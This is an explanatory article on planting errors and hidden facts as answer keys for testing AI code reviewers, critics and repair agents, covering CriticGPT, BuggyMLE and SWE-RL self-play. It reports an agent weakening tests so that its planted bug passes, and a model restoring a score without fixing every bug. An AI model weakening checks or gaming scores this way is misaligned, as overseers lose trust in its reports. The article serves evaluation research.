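# Planted errors and hidden facts as known answers in tests of AI agents and their reviewers

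## Why experimenters plant errors and facts

Error planting measures how well a person or machine finds mistakes. An experimenter deliberately puts a flaw into a piece of work, records what and where it is, and gives the work to a reviewer who has not seen the record. Software engineers adopted the method in the 1970s, calling it fault seeding, error seeding or bebugging. AI researchers now use it to test language models that check code, data and text. They also plant facts, usually in a large collection of documents or records, to test whether a model searching the collection finds them.

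Experimenters plant errors and facts so that they know what a model should find. An *agent*, an AI model that works through many steps with tools such as a command line or a database, can write a thousand lines of code or a long report in a single run. Suppose a second model reviews the code and reports six problems. An engineer can check those six in an afternoon, but can't tell how many the reviewer missed, because nobody has a complete list of the problems. Six would be an excellent result if the code had seven problems but a poor one if it had sixty.

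For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a *critic*, a model that writes out the problems in a piece of work. They needed people to rank its critiques of code that ChatGPT had written, but style could sway these raters. The raters might also struggle to verify an obscure claim or notice an important problem that a critique had left out, and many of ChatGPT's answers contained no serious error. So the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the answers and explain each one as if they had caught it in code review. With that explanation, a rater can tell much more easily whether a critique caught the bug.

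A critic is one kind of *reviewer*, a person or model that checks work for errors. An *overseer* is a reviewer whose verdict decides which work a team accepts or which answers earn a reward in training. OpenAI's raters were overseers because the company trains ChatGPT on human ratings, so training may reward errors that the raters overlook.

### One planted error, from start to score

This function adds up a shop's sales over a period:

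```python
def sales_between(orders, first_day, last_day):
    """Total value of orders from first_day to last_day, both included."""
    total = 0
    for order in orders:
        if first_day <= order.day <= last_day:
            total += order.value
    return total
```

The experimenter first confirms that the function works as described, then changes line 5 to `if first_day <= order.day < last_day:`. Removing one character makes the function leave out every order from the last day. This is a *planted error*, a flaw that someone adds on purpose, recording its place and nature in an *answer key*. An entry might read: "Line 5, the second comparison excludes the last day. For a single order of 100 on day 31 and a period from day 1 to day 31, the correct result is 100 and the altered function returns 0."

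The reviewer gets the altered function without the key and comments that orders from the last day drop out of the total, that the function crashes on an empty list, and that cancelled orders count as sales. The first comment matches the key, so the experimenter scores the planted error as found. The second is false, because an empty list gives a total of 0. The third may well be right, but the key has no entry for it, because such a mistake would be a *natural error*, one that the function's author made without being asked to. The key lists only the planted error, so the experimenter knows no more than before about the rest of the function.

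A usable test needs many such items. If the reviewer catches the planted error in seven of ten altered functions, its *recall*, the share of the errors present that it reports, is 70%, counting only planted errors. The experimenter should also include ten functions without errors. If the reviewer calls two of those faulty, its *false alarm rate*, the share of sound items it calls faulty, is 20%.

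Recall alone can make a reviewer look better than it is, since one that objects to everything misses nothing. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had a model audit scientific code that another model had written, reading each piece eight times. The auditor flagged 87.7% of the defective pieces in at least one of the eight readings, but it also flagged 68.7% of the correct ones. Dong then reworded the task so that the auditor judged a single step of the program and not the whole research problem. On the same code, false alarms fell to 36.0% and recall to 72.8%. Experimenters also need to check the items they count as correct. In two further experiments, on reported results and on data, some of the auditor's objections to "clean" items were correct, because Dong had accidentally built real defects into them.

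Flagging a result is also weaker evidence that a reviewer found the planted error than correctly describing the error. Dong's auditor was given 25 fabricated results, each falsified consistently across the report, the results file and the run log. It flagged 23 of them but made a sound comment about the fault itself for only 21.

Experimenters plant *hidden facts* in much the same way as errors, though the material need not contain anything wrong. A hidden fact is information that an experimenter places in an environment so that an agent can learn it only by finding it there. For example, the experimenter might write in one of four hundred emails that a supplier has moved a delivery from 3 March to 17 March, and then ask the agent when the goods will arrive. Because the experimenter made up the date, the agent cannot remember it from its training data. The agent can still guess, so a good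 hidden fact is hard to guess.

### From radar screens to programs

The practice predates AI review by about seventy years. In 1952 RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, began by showing synthetic air traffic on mock radar scopes to 28 college students in a model air-defence centre. *The Story of SDD* (Marzocco, 1956), an internal RAND history, describes how the work then moved to real radar stations. Engineers developed equipment that turned spots on 70-millimetre film into blips on the crews' own scopes. The equipment had to allow a quick switch back to live data. Staff built each two-hour exercise from a library of flights, and a computer calculated the position of every blip, so the trainers knew exactly what was on the scopes. The Air Force then asked RAND to provide the same kind of training for its new computerised air-defence network, SAGE (Semi-Automatic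 Ground Environment). *SAGE SYSTEM*, a set of technical notes, describes a simulator permanently built into the network for testing and on-the-job training.

Gerald Weinberg carried the idea over to software in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971), as a steady practice rather than an occasional exercise. His model was radar, where an operator may watch a screen for eight hours for an event as rare as an unidentified aircraft. Weinberg reported that tests had shown operators needed some artificial events to stay alert. Because the system controlled those events, it could also score each operator. Weinberg proposed a similar system for programmers, which would put random errors into a program under test, record their location and nature, and hide the record from the programmer. His main aims were to cure overconfidence and to train and motivate programmers, since they would know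 that the program contained errors and that somebody else had put them there. The share of planted errors that a programmer found would also give a rough idea of how well the search for unknown errors was going. Harlan Mills at IBM soon turned this measure into a formula for the number of errors remaining. In a later, joking alphabet of bugs, Weinberg mentioned only the measuring purpose and hoped that people would remember to remove the planted bugs.

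Experiments have supported the claim about alertness. In *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding*, Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994) ran five experiments, the fifth with trained sonar operators, in which they injected artificial signals and told the watchers how they had done. Detection improved markedly and false alarms rose modestly. This effect can also mislead an experimenter, because people who expect planted targets may search harder than they would on an ordinary day.

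The best evidence on whether scores on planted targets carry over to real ones comes from airports. Screening machines project X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags and log whether the screener reacts. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace this method to proposals for radar monitors that were already familiar in 1964. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport. For 474 of the screeners, they also had results from covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint, and scores on the projected images predicted those results. A reliable score required about 100 projections per screener and images hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them.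 In earlier research, screeners at an international airport had judged about a third of such images unrealistic, so scores can apparently predict how well screeners detect real items even when some of the planted images look false.

A projected gun at least looks like a gun, but Weinberg conceded from the start that nobody could imitate real bugs as well as the Air Force could imitate real aircraft.

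### Known answers from other sources

Experimenters can get known answers without planting anything, most familiarly through automatic tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and mark it defective if an output is wrong. Dong counted a short Python function as defective when it passed the tests that the auditor could see but failed a hidden set. Such tests may require behaviour that the task description never specified. The first three families of auditing models missed 57 of Dong's 110 defective functions in every reading. Two model raters later agreed that for 44 of those 57, the description did not determine the answer that the hidden tests required, which makes those misses hard to blame on the reviewer.

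Labeling takes up experts' scarce time, and experts can reliably judge only what they have read. McAleese and colleagues' contractors took around fifty minutes to critique a single answer. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One scientist thought an AI reviewer's point about a paper's code seemed correct, but could not be certain without having gone through all of the code. Another, judging reviews of a different paper, checked points with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the resulting labels are partly a second model's opinion.

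Bugs that developers have already found and fixed have the great advantage of being natural errors. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from such bugs. They traced each bug to the code change that contained it and asked agents to review that change. They preferred fixed bugs to the usual answer key, the comments that human reviewers left at the time, because such comments include quibbles and omit valid points. This method requires heavy filtering, and the resulting list still includes only bugs that somebody noticed. The researchers kept 865 bugs from the 8,639 review discussions they sampled.

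Experimenters who plant errors have to make each one and verify that it is an error, and the result is artificial. In return, they can choose how many errors there are and of what kind, and they can use new code that has no history of bug reports.

### Code review in 2026

AI agents now write much of the world's new code and review a good deal of it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. LeadDev, a publisher for engineers, ran the survey, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. Of the respondents, 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those same agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Still, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before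 it goes in, though 58% said that they understand the intent of such code but not every detail. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 developers and put AI's share of committed code at 42%. CodeRabbit and Sonar both benefit when customers worry about review, so these figures are best taken as a rough indication of scale.

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), which reviews earlier studies, concludes that bugs are widespread in such code. AI reviewers have improved quickly at finding bugs. On the public part of the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the best agent caught 71.9% of the known bugs within its first five comments, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. The agents' performance dropped by as much as 25.5% on code from two private industrial repositories, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge of the wider project.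 False alarms also matter in daily use because repeated ones quickly erode developers' trust in a tool, as *WitnessGym* (2026) points out.

A reviewer's score on public code may not predict how well it reviews a company's own code, and few companies measure that. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% said that their organisations track the defects that reach production, and 24% said that theirs track no review metrics at all. Yang and colleagues advise developers to build a benchmark from their own repositories. This requires a long record of bugs and fixes, and for a young project without one, planting errors is the obvious substitute.

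## How an error is planted and checked

A team that plants errors in its own repository has to be sure that each change really is an error. Removing one character from `sales_between` made one because the change meets four conditions:

- It breaks the specification, under which orders from the last day count.
- A permitted input reaches it. Any order dated on or after the first day brings the program to the altered comparison.
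- It has an observable effect, since the total can come out too low.
- The experimenter has recorded its place and nature in the answer key.

A planted error can break the specification without affecting the program's behaviour, for example when it is in a function that nothing calls. A program can also run the faulty code and still give the right result, as `sales_between` does for any period with no orders on the last day. Experimenters therefore use an *execution check*, in which they run the altered program to confirm that the planted error changes its behaviour. Usually they run the project's existing tests and keep the change if a test that used to pass now fails. This is why the bugs in *WitnessGym* are all in code that existing tests run.

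The conditions also apply to data, where an agent "reaches" an error by finding the evidence against it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) falsifies what software tools report to an agent. In one case, an airline's booking tool reports that it has changed a reservation, although the stored reservation is unchanged. An agent that could not check the report could hardly be blamed for believing it, so each case has a "fault contract", which records the false statement and the evidence that refutes it. *SSCBench* includes a case only if the agent could get that evidence by ordinary, permitted steps before it first relies on the statement. In the airline case, the agent only has to look up the reservation again.

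### Hard cases

Software testers call a program with one small mechanical change, such as a flipped comparison, a *mutant*. A mutant that behaves exactly like the original is an *equivalent mutant*. For example, a loop might find the largest of several whole numbers with the line `if n > best: best = n`. Changing `>` to `>=` only makes the loop replace the best number so far with an equal one, so the result is always the same. This mutant fails the first condition, that a planted error must break something. If an experimenter lists it in the answer key anyway, a reviewer who correctly approves the code will be marked as having missed an error.

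*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that between 4% and 39% of mutants are equivalent, meaning they behave the same as the original program. If 39% were equivalent and nobody removed them, a perfect reviewer would have a recall of only 61%. No general procedure can determine whether two programs always behave the same, but language models can make good guesses. Shu and colleagues tested 13 of them on 3,302 pairs of Java programs and 1,088 pairs of C programs. The models beat ten older methods on the F1 score, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of reports that are true. Small code models trained on labelled pairs did best, ahead of models that were only given instructions.

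An experimenter who plants errors has an easier job than a tester who must classify every mutant. If the original and changed programs give different results on even one input, they are not equivalent, so the experimenter can keep only the changes for which such an input is found. But this also discards real errors that the tests miss, which are the errors for which a reviewer is most useful.

A change can also alter a program's behaviour without making it worse. Suppose the experimenter makes `sales_between` skip cancelled orders. The total changes and a test may fail, but many shops would prefer the new total. Since the function's description doesn't mention cancelled orders, the change is a valid planted error only if the experimenter first adds a sentence saying that the total must include them.

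Two errors can cancel each other out. If `sales_between` drops the last day, and the code that calls it passes a last day that is one day too late, the totals come out right. Each function is wrong by its own description, but a test of the whole program won't detect either error, and a reviewer who corrects only one makes the totals wrong. Other errors cause failures only in combination. In *FixReverter*, Zhang, Patterson and colleagues (2022) planted nearly 8,000 bugs in ten programs and tested them with five fuzzers, tools that feed a program many generated inputs to make it crash. They traced the crashes to 219 bugs that could crash a program alone and 221 combinations in which every bug had to be present. An experimenter can avoid both problems by planting only one error in each copy of the program, but this needs many more copies.

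### Ways of planting

The cheapest method is mechanical mutation, in which a program edits code by fixed rules, such as removing a condition or swapping one operator for another. The experimenter controls the kind of error and its location, and can repeat the procedure at will. However, the errors are only as varied as the rules, which don't depend on what the code is for. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) used this method and three that rely on a language model to make practice tasks for coding agents from 128 Python repositories. It kept only changes that broke at least one previously passing test.

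| Method | Changes that broke a test | Average cost per attempt | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical edits | 40.2% | 0.00¢ | 5 |
| Model asked to put a bug into a function | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 3 |
| Model asked to write a function afresh from its description | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 24 |
| Model asked to undo a past change to the project | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 14 |

A change that breaks no test may be harmless, or it may do harm that the tests don't cover, and running the tests can't settle which. The full collection of 50,137 tasks cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one person's work. Some of its errors are, strictly speaking, natural, because the model was asked only to write a function afresh and introduced a bug by accident. Asking a model outright for a bug gave the highest yield of the four methods, but the resulting bugs were the least useful for training. Yang and colleagues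 trained a small model on successful repairs of each kind of error and then tested it on real issues from GitHub projects. It resolved 5.7% of the issues after training on the requested bugs and between 8.6% and 9.2% after training on the other kinds, with margins of error below two percentage points.

Undoing a past fix brings back a real mistake, so past fixes can serve as models for planted errors. Zhang and colleagues examined 814 security flaws from a public catalogue, spending ten minutes on each, and drew three patterns from 170 of the fixes. In the most common pattern, the developer had added a check that stops the function when a value is invalid. Their tool searches other programs for checks of the same form and deletes them. Before deleting a check, it analyses the code without running it, to confirm that the program may reach that point and that the unchecked value may later cause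 a crash. This method gives close control over the kind of error and bases it on real cases, but the analysis cannot prove that any input will trigger the bug. The fuzzers triggered only 219 of the nearly 8,000 bugs individually, and nobody knows how many of the others can be triggered at all, so missing one is weak evidence of a fault in the fuzzer.

A model can also learn directly from people's mistakes. In *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way after finding that models without such training plant poor bugs. In an older dataset, GPT-4 had marked one of its bugs with the comment "Here is the bug", and 832 of the 1,414 Python programs were not valid Python. Szalontai and colleagues collected 10,310 pairs of programs submitted to coding exercises, each containing a rejected attempt and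 a similar accepted one by the same person. They trained the model to turn the correct version into the faulty one by writing a diff, which marks each line to delete or insert, because models that had to write the faulty program directly often returned the original unchanged. They generated ten versions of each correct program, then removed duplicates, invalid code, excessive rewrites and versions that still passed all the tests, which left 3.67 on average. The programs are short, typically about ten lines, and the model learned from mistakes made in exercises, not in the maintenance of large systems.

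People who plant errors can target a particular weakness and explain what they did, as OpenAI's contractors did when they tampered with ChatGPT's answers. DARPA, the US defence research agency, also used people to plant flaws for its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest between automatic systems that find and repair security flaws. *PatchIsland* (2026) reports that experts wrote these flaws by hand, modelled them on real ones and put them into widely used open-source programs such as OpenSSL and log4j. Each error takes an expert's time, so collections made this way are small.

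The newest method is to tell an agent to break a repository. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, train one model at Meta both to plant bugs and to repair them. The planting agent explores the project, works out how to run its tests and submits a bug together with a second change that removes or weakens the tests that would expose it. This gets round the bias of the execution check: the full tests prove that the bug is real, and the weakened ones let it pass, as they would a bug that had escaped notice. Automatic checks then confirm that

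- the chosen tests pass on the original code,
- enough of them fail once the bug is in,
- some of the failing tests pass again after the weakening, and
- restoring any one of the altered files makes at least one failing test pass, so that no file is in the bug for show.

The researchers also erase the project's version history, where the repairing agent could otherwise look up the original code.

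The planting agent's reward in training also controls how difficult the bugs are. When some repair attempts succeed and others fail, the reward for a valid bug is 1 − 1.8*s*, where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed. The reward is therefore 0.82 if one attempt in ten succeeds and 0.1 if half do. It is −0.8 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and −1 if the bug is invalid. The agent learns to plant bugs that are hard but possible to fix, though difficulty is measured against only one model.

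When Wei and colleagues simply told an agent to plant bugs, it soon settled for trivial one-line changes. They got better bugs by telling it to delete whole pieces of code or reverse old changes. They concede that large gaps in the code are unlike most real bugs, so they also reuse the repairing agent's failed attempts as new tasks. These attempts contain natural errors, which the agent made without being told to, on top of the planted one.

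### Rules and models compared in OpenStack

How an error shows up can depend on whether a rule or a language model wrote it. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) tested this on OpenStack, open-source software for running a cloud. They altered one function at a time in Nova, the OpenStack service that manages virtual machines, and Cinder, the one that manages storage. After each change, they started a virtual machine, attached a storage volume, wrote to it and read the data back, rebooted the machine, and deleted everything. Some of the errors came from ProFIPy, a tool that applies handwritten rules. The others came from two language models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, trained on 5,007 real bugs from released Python code.

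All three sources supplied a fault for 37 of the functions. The routine reached 34 of the functions altered by the rules, and a failure became visible in 19 of those cases. The figures were 36 and 18 for DeepSeek-Coder, and 37 and 22 for Qwen2.5-Coder. Of the 107 faults that ran, 48 left no trace in OpenStack's responses, its logs or the state of the machines. OpenStack may have absorbed the error, the routine may not have used the part that the error affected, or the altered code may have been equivalent to the original. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so the fact that altered code ran doesn't show that it caused an error.

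In the 20 Nova functions among the 37, one model's faults crashed a service at start-up six times and the other's five times, while the rule-based faults did so once. The rules produced seven silent failures, in which OpenStack reports success but leaves something unusable, while the models produced two and four respectively. De Rosa and colleagues point to the size of the changes as an explanation. A rule typically alters a single expression, and the program continues with a wrong value, while a model often rewrites several statements and disrupts the service immediately. The smaller changes look more useful for testing reviewers who can run the code, since anybody who starts the program will notice a crash.

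These small numbers come from one routine and one old version of OpenStack, so they do not establish that either method is better. They do support De Rosa and colleagues' advice to ask a model for a single change and check that it made no others, because a model that rewrites half a function may plant two errors when the experimenter has recorded only one. De Rosa and colleagues also suggest turning the best errors a model invents into fixed rules, so that anyone can reproduce them exactly.

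### BuggyMLE, step by step

In *BuggyMLE*, a Google project, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) let an agent plant any errors it chooses and put most of their effort into checking them. They start from code that trains machine-learning models, for example to recognise dog breeds in photographs, and then reports a score. They accept a repository only if it runs quickly, gives a stable score across runs and responds to changes in the code.

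An agent called the injector explores the repository and plants bugs wherever they fit, from loading the data to writing out the predictions. The researchers adjust the difficulty by setting how many files, places and lines it must change. A script then runs the altered program, which must either crash or finish with a valid score that is worse than the original's by more than three standard deviations. The standard deviation comes from runs of the unaltered code, whose scores vary slightly because training involves chance. If those runs averaged 0.900 with a standard deviation of 0.004, the altered program would have to score below 0.888. Where nobody has measured this variation, the score must fall by at least 10%. When a set of changes fails the check, the injector gets an explanation and can try again, up to five times.

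This proves that the set as a whole does harm, but one bad change among ten could cause all of it. A second agent, the oracle, therefore reverts changes one after another, starting with those likely to matter most, until the score returns to normal. It then applies each change alone to the clean repository and runs the program. A change that causes a crash or a significant fall in the score goes into the answer key as a verified bug. A change that has no effect is a *decoy*, which a careless searcher may mistake for the planted error. A change that raises the score gets its own label.

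Testing each change alone resolves most of the hard cases. It identifies equivalent changes as decoys, labels improvements as such, and prevents one bug from masking another. Of the 364 changes in the first version of the benchmark, 97 had no material effect on the final score, so without this step more than a quarter of the answer key would have been wrong. The procedure would still misclassify a change that does harm only in combination with others, since it has no effect alone. It also counts a change as harmful only if it lowers the final score. But 94 of the 97 belong to a class that may alter the validation score, which developers watch during training, and an engineer would call a change that falsifies that score a bug.

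For the repair test, the researchers prepared 22 repositories at four levels of difficulty. The repairing agent sees neither the clean code nor a list of bugs. A repair counts as full only if the score returns to at least 99% of the original, the affected parts of the program stay in use, and a judging model confirms that every planted bug is gone. The table shows the share of repositories that each model fully repaired.

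| Model | 1 bug | 5 bugs | 10 bugs | About 50 bugs (23 to 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.5% | 31.8% | 13.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.9% | 27.3% | 31.8% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 77.3% | 18.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.3% | 13.6% | 13.6% | 4.5% |

Much of this decline occurs because a full repair requires fixing every bug, which becomes less likely as bugs are added. At the ten-bug level, Opus 5.5 fixed 81% of the individual bugs. If it had an independent 81% chance of fixing each one, it would fix all ten in about 12% of repositories, close to the 13.6% it achieved. Sonnet 5.5 fixed 86% of the individual bugs at the highest level but did not fully repair any repository. The full-repair rate is therefore a poor measure of how much harder each bug becomes to fix when other bugs are present.

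The answer key lets an experimenter check whether a restored score reflects a complete repair. With ten bugs planted, Opus 5.5 restored the score in 64% of the repositories but fixed every bug in only 14%. Where it restored the score without fixing every bug, it had made up for the remaining bugs with improvements elsewhere, and an experimenter looking only at the score would have counted the repair as complete.

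Wu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rate how realistic each bug was, from 1 for open sabotage to 5 for an honest oversight. Nearly half of the bugs in the test received a 4 or 5. A machine-learning engineer who had not seen these ratings then examined 30 randomly chosen bugs and judged 27 of them plausible in real projects. This is one person's opinion, and a sample of 30 is compatible with a true share from about 74% to 97%. The engineer did not assess how common such bugs are.

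The more realistic bugs were harder to repair. Claude Sonnet 5 completely removed 16% of those rated 4 or 5, but 27% to 28% of the rest, and all ten models the researchers examined bug by bug did worst on the realistic ones. A bug in the dog-breed repository shows why. The program should switch the model into training mode before every pass through the data, but the altered version does so only before the first. Part of the model then stays frozen for 44 of the 45 passes. Nothing crashes, and each line looks normal by itself. Crude planted bugs may thus make a repairing agent look better than it is. But realism may not be the whole cause, because the researchers did not vary it separately from other traits, such as whether a bug shows up in the validation score. Bugs that don't show up there were also harder to fix. One shifted the labels by one place and left a validation score of 0.953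 but a final score of 0.017.

Training on planted bugs also helped with natural ones. Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on repositories with one to dozens of planted bugs. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from software projects unrelated to the training material, the share it resolved rose from 24% to 33%. Part of the gain might come from better tool use, since the share of its tool calls that failed fell from about a quarter to about 1%. But a version trained only to imitate other models' repairs used tools nearly as well and resolved just 18%. Versions trained on only easy or only hard repositories also did worse than the untrained model, resolving 17% and 22%. Planted and natural bugs evidently require some of the same skills, but the model improved on natural bugs only when its training covered the whole range of difficulty.

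### What the answer key leaves out

Even a careful check that a planted error is present cannot prove that nothing else is wrong. In BuggyMLE, the researchers set aside 200 supposedly clean repositories for training, then dropped 16 because suspiciously high scores suggested that the programs had access to the answers they were meant to predict.

An experimenter who scores only against a list of known errors will count a correct report of any other error as a false alarm. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), an account of one of the systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, teams in that contest could also score with flaws that nobody had planted, provided they supplied an input that triggered the flaw. *Active-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for bugs without a bug report to guide them, similarly requires an agent that fixes something beyond the recorded bugs to write tests that fail on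 the old code and pass on the new. A model then judges whether the tests concern those bugs. This rule prevents agents from getting credit for invented bugs, but it also denies credit to an agent that is right about a bug and writes a poor test for it.

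## Critics tested on planted bugs

Two years before OpenAI's work on code critics, a team at the company planted flaws in summaries to test whether a critic's comments helped people. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write critiques by imitating human-written ones. Each summary covered one aspect of a text. For example, one story was about a humble king who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. The summary of its setting described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention the game.

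In the experiment, contractors listed as many different problems as they could find in a summary. For each summary, one person worked alone, and another also saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. The people with critiques listed about 50% more problems. But people may accept plausible critiques that are wrong, so a longer list doesn't prove a better review.

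The team needed summaries with known flaws, so contractors who had written an honest summary wrote a second one that was meant to mislead. They aimed for a severe flaw that would take readers a long time to recognise, such as a statement contradicting an obscure part of the text or the omission of an important detail. As an answer key, they also wrote down the critiques that a careful reader should make, usually just one. Later they checked whether other people had found the intended flaw and judged whether their other critiques were valid.

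People working alone found the intended flaw 27% of the time, and people given the model's critiques found it 45% of the time (standard error of 5 percentage points for each). The share of critiques that the writers considered valid was similar, 73% without help and 71% with it, so the model's suggestions had not filled the lists with false objections. The number of valid, novel critiques per summary rose only from 0.18 to 0.24, which is within the margin of error, so the clear evidence of benefit is limited to the planted flaws.

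The writers judged critiques of their own work, which is not ideal. The task was also fairly easy for people, taking them about ten minutes at most. Saunders and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for harder tasks.

### Tampering with ChatGPT's code

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues tested a critic on a harder task. CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, reviewed answers consisting mostly of Python code, taken from ChatGPT's training data. The contractors who planted bugs in the answers came from the same pool as the people who rated ChatGPT's answers, and reported a median of five years' experience with Python.

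After inserting a bug, a contractor ran a critic on the altered code and was supposed to confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, so a bug caught twice could still pass. The team did not enforce this strictly, but the check still made the bugs noticeably harder for both researchers and critics to find. The team replaced the critic twice during the project, so many bugs were chosen to get past ordinary ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT. This selection puts models at a disadvantage in any comparison with people, because nobody checked whether a human reviewer would also miss the bugs.

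The main measure, *critique-bug inclusion*, was whether a critique pointed out a particular bug specified beforehand. Raters read a description of the bug and scored each critique from 1, "definitely missed", to 7, "definitely included". They saw four critiques side by side without knowing who or what had written them. They also rated whether each critique missed any severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem, how concise it was and how good it was overall. Separate questions are useful because a critique may describe a serious bug correctly but also make a false claim, or may be accurate but raise only minor points.

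Training went as follows:

1. A contractor tampered with an answer and described each bug. The team also included some unaltered answers.
2. The critic wrote several critiques of the answer.
3. The contractor ranked three of these critiques together with a "gold" critique made from the contractor's own bug descriptions.
4. The team trained a reward model, which learns to predict how highly people will rate a critique.
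5. The team then trained the critic by reinforcement learning, so that it became more likely to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

CriticGPT also used a search to write critiques. The program made the critic quote a passage of the answer and comment on it, generated four versions and kept the best two. It then generated four continuations of each, starting with another quotation. Four rounds gave 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidates, and the program picked the one with the highest *r* + λ*h*, where *r* is the reward model's score, *h* is the number of quoted passages and λ is a weight the researchers chose. A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false or trivial complaints.

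Raters agreed more often about the overall quality of critiques when they had a *reference bug*, a known bug with a written description. When two contractors compared critiques of a poorly rated answer that nobody had tampered with, they often disagreed about which critique was better. One might prefer a long list of objections and the other a short one, and neither might know which objections mattered. Whether a critique mentions a particular bug is closer to a question of fact, and raters agreed on it much more often than on the other questions.

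### What the critics caught

On code with inserted bugs, CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more bugs than the contractors did, and raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews. Contractors also sometimes didn't know the Python library, and some bugs were very hard to spot. The team claimed only that the models beat a representative sample of the people whose ratings trained ChatGPT, not the best human reviewers.

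The second test used ChatGPT's own bugs, taken from answers that an earlier rater had marked down while pointing out a clear problem. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a contractor's in 62.8% of comparisons (69% confidence interval 60.5% to 65.1%) and to ordinary ChatGPT's in 62.7%. A bug that one person has caught is likely to be easy for another to catch, so CriticGPT's smaller lead over people doesn't by itself show that it did badly on natural errors.

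The models invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT, though still often. In one published example, ChatGPT had written a function that should open only files inside `/safedir`, but it only checked whether the path began with that string. CriticGPT correctly warned that files in a similarly named directory would pass the check. It also objected that the function opened files only for reading, although the task had not asked for anything else.

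To test teams of people and models, the researchers gave contractors a review form that CriticGPT had already filled in. Contractors commonly kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. Raters preferred the resulting critiques to those of unaided contractors in 60.4% of comparisons. The teams were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT alone. They made fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT but more than unaided contractors. Adjusting the length of CriticGPT's critiques could not achieve as good a balance between comprehensiveness and false or trivial complaints.

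So the contractors helped mainly by removing bad comments. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), a controlled experiment with issues injected into code, suggests a drawback of working this way. Developers who started from an automated review found no more of the injected issues than developers who reviewed by hand. They found almost none that the automated review had missed, and ChatGPT had missed some severe ones. If people mostly edit a model's review, they probably won't find many issues beyond those the model found.

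### From inserted bugs to natural ones

Raters scored the inserted bugs as more severe than the detected ones. The inserted bugs were also harder to find, as contractors' critiques of the tampered code were less often comprehensive. Neither set resembles the full range of ChatGPT's errors, because contractors had tried to make the inserted bugs subtle and a person had already noticed the detected ones. Both sets leave out the natural errors that nobody has noticed yet, which matter most to an overseer.

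Newer results on natural bugs suggest that this gap matters. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark of fixed bugs, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the code was merged but only 64.2% of those found afterwards. A test made only from errors that human reviewers caught would have overstated the agent's recall on the errors they missed.

Training on inserted bugs also taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. This can happen because comments about a type of error that contractors seldom plant will seldom match a reference bug, so the critic gains little reward by making them. Because of these omissions, CriticGPT without the search did better relative to ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on detected ones. On detected bugs, this version could even be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT, although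 ChatGPT had also received more training. Compared with a version of ChatGPT whose training was more similar in scale, CriticGPT had better precision and recall on detected bugs.

The team also trained critics without any tampered code. In automatic ratings by GPT-4, these critics did much worse on both inserted and detected bugs. The researchers suspect that raters' disagreements about the unaltered answers produced a poor reward model. If so, the written description is the valuable part of a planted bug. The unaltered answers had no such descriptions, so the experiment can't show whether natural bugs with equally good descriptions would have worked as well.

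McAleese and colleagues' most direct test of whether critiques lead people to the right verdict was a trial on competition programming. They collected pairs of ChatGPT solutions to hard problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed because of a natural error. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code, and critiques of both solutions did not help them significantly. The researchers suspect that the trial was unfair to the critic, since they had sampled many solutions to get suitable pairs but gave the critic only one attempt at each. The critic was also an early version without the search.

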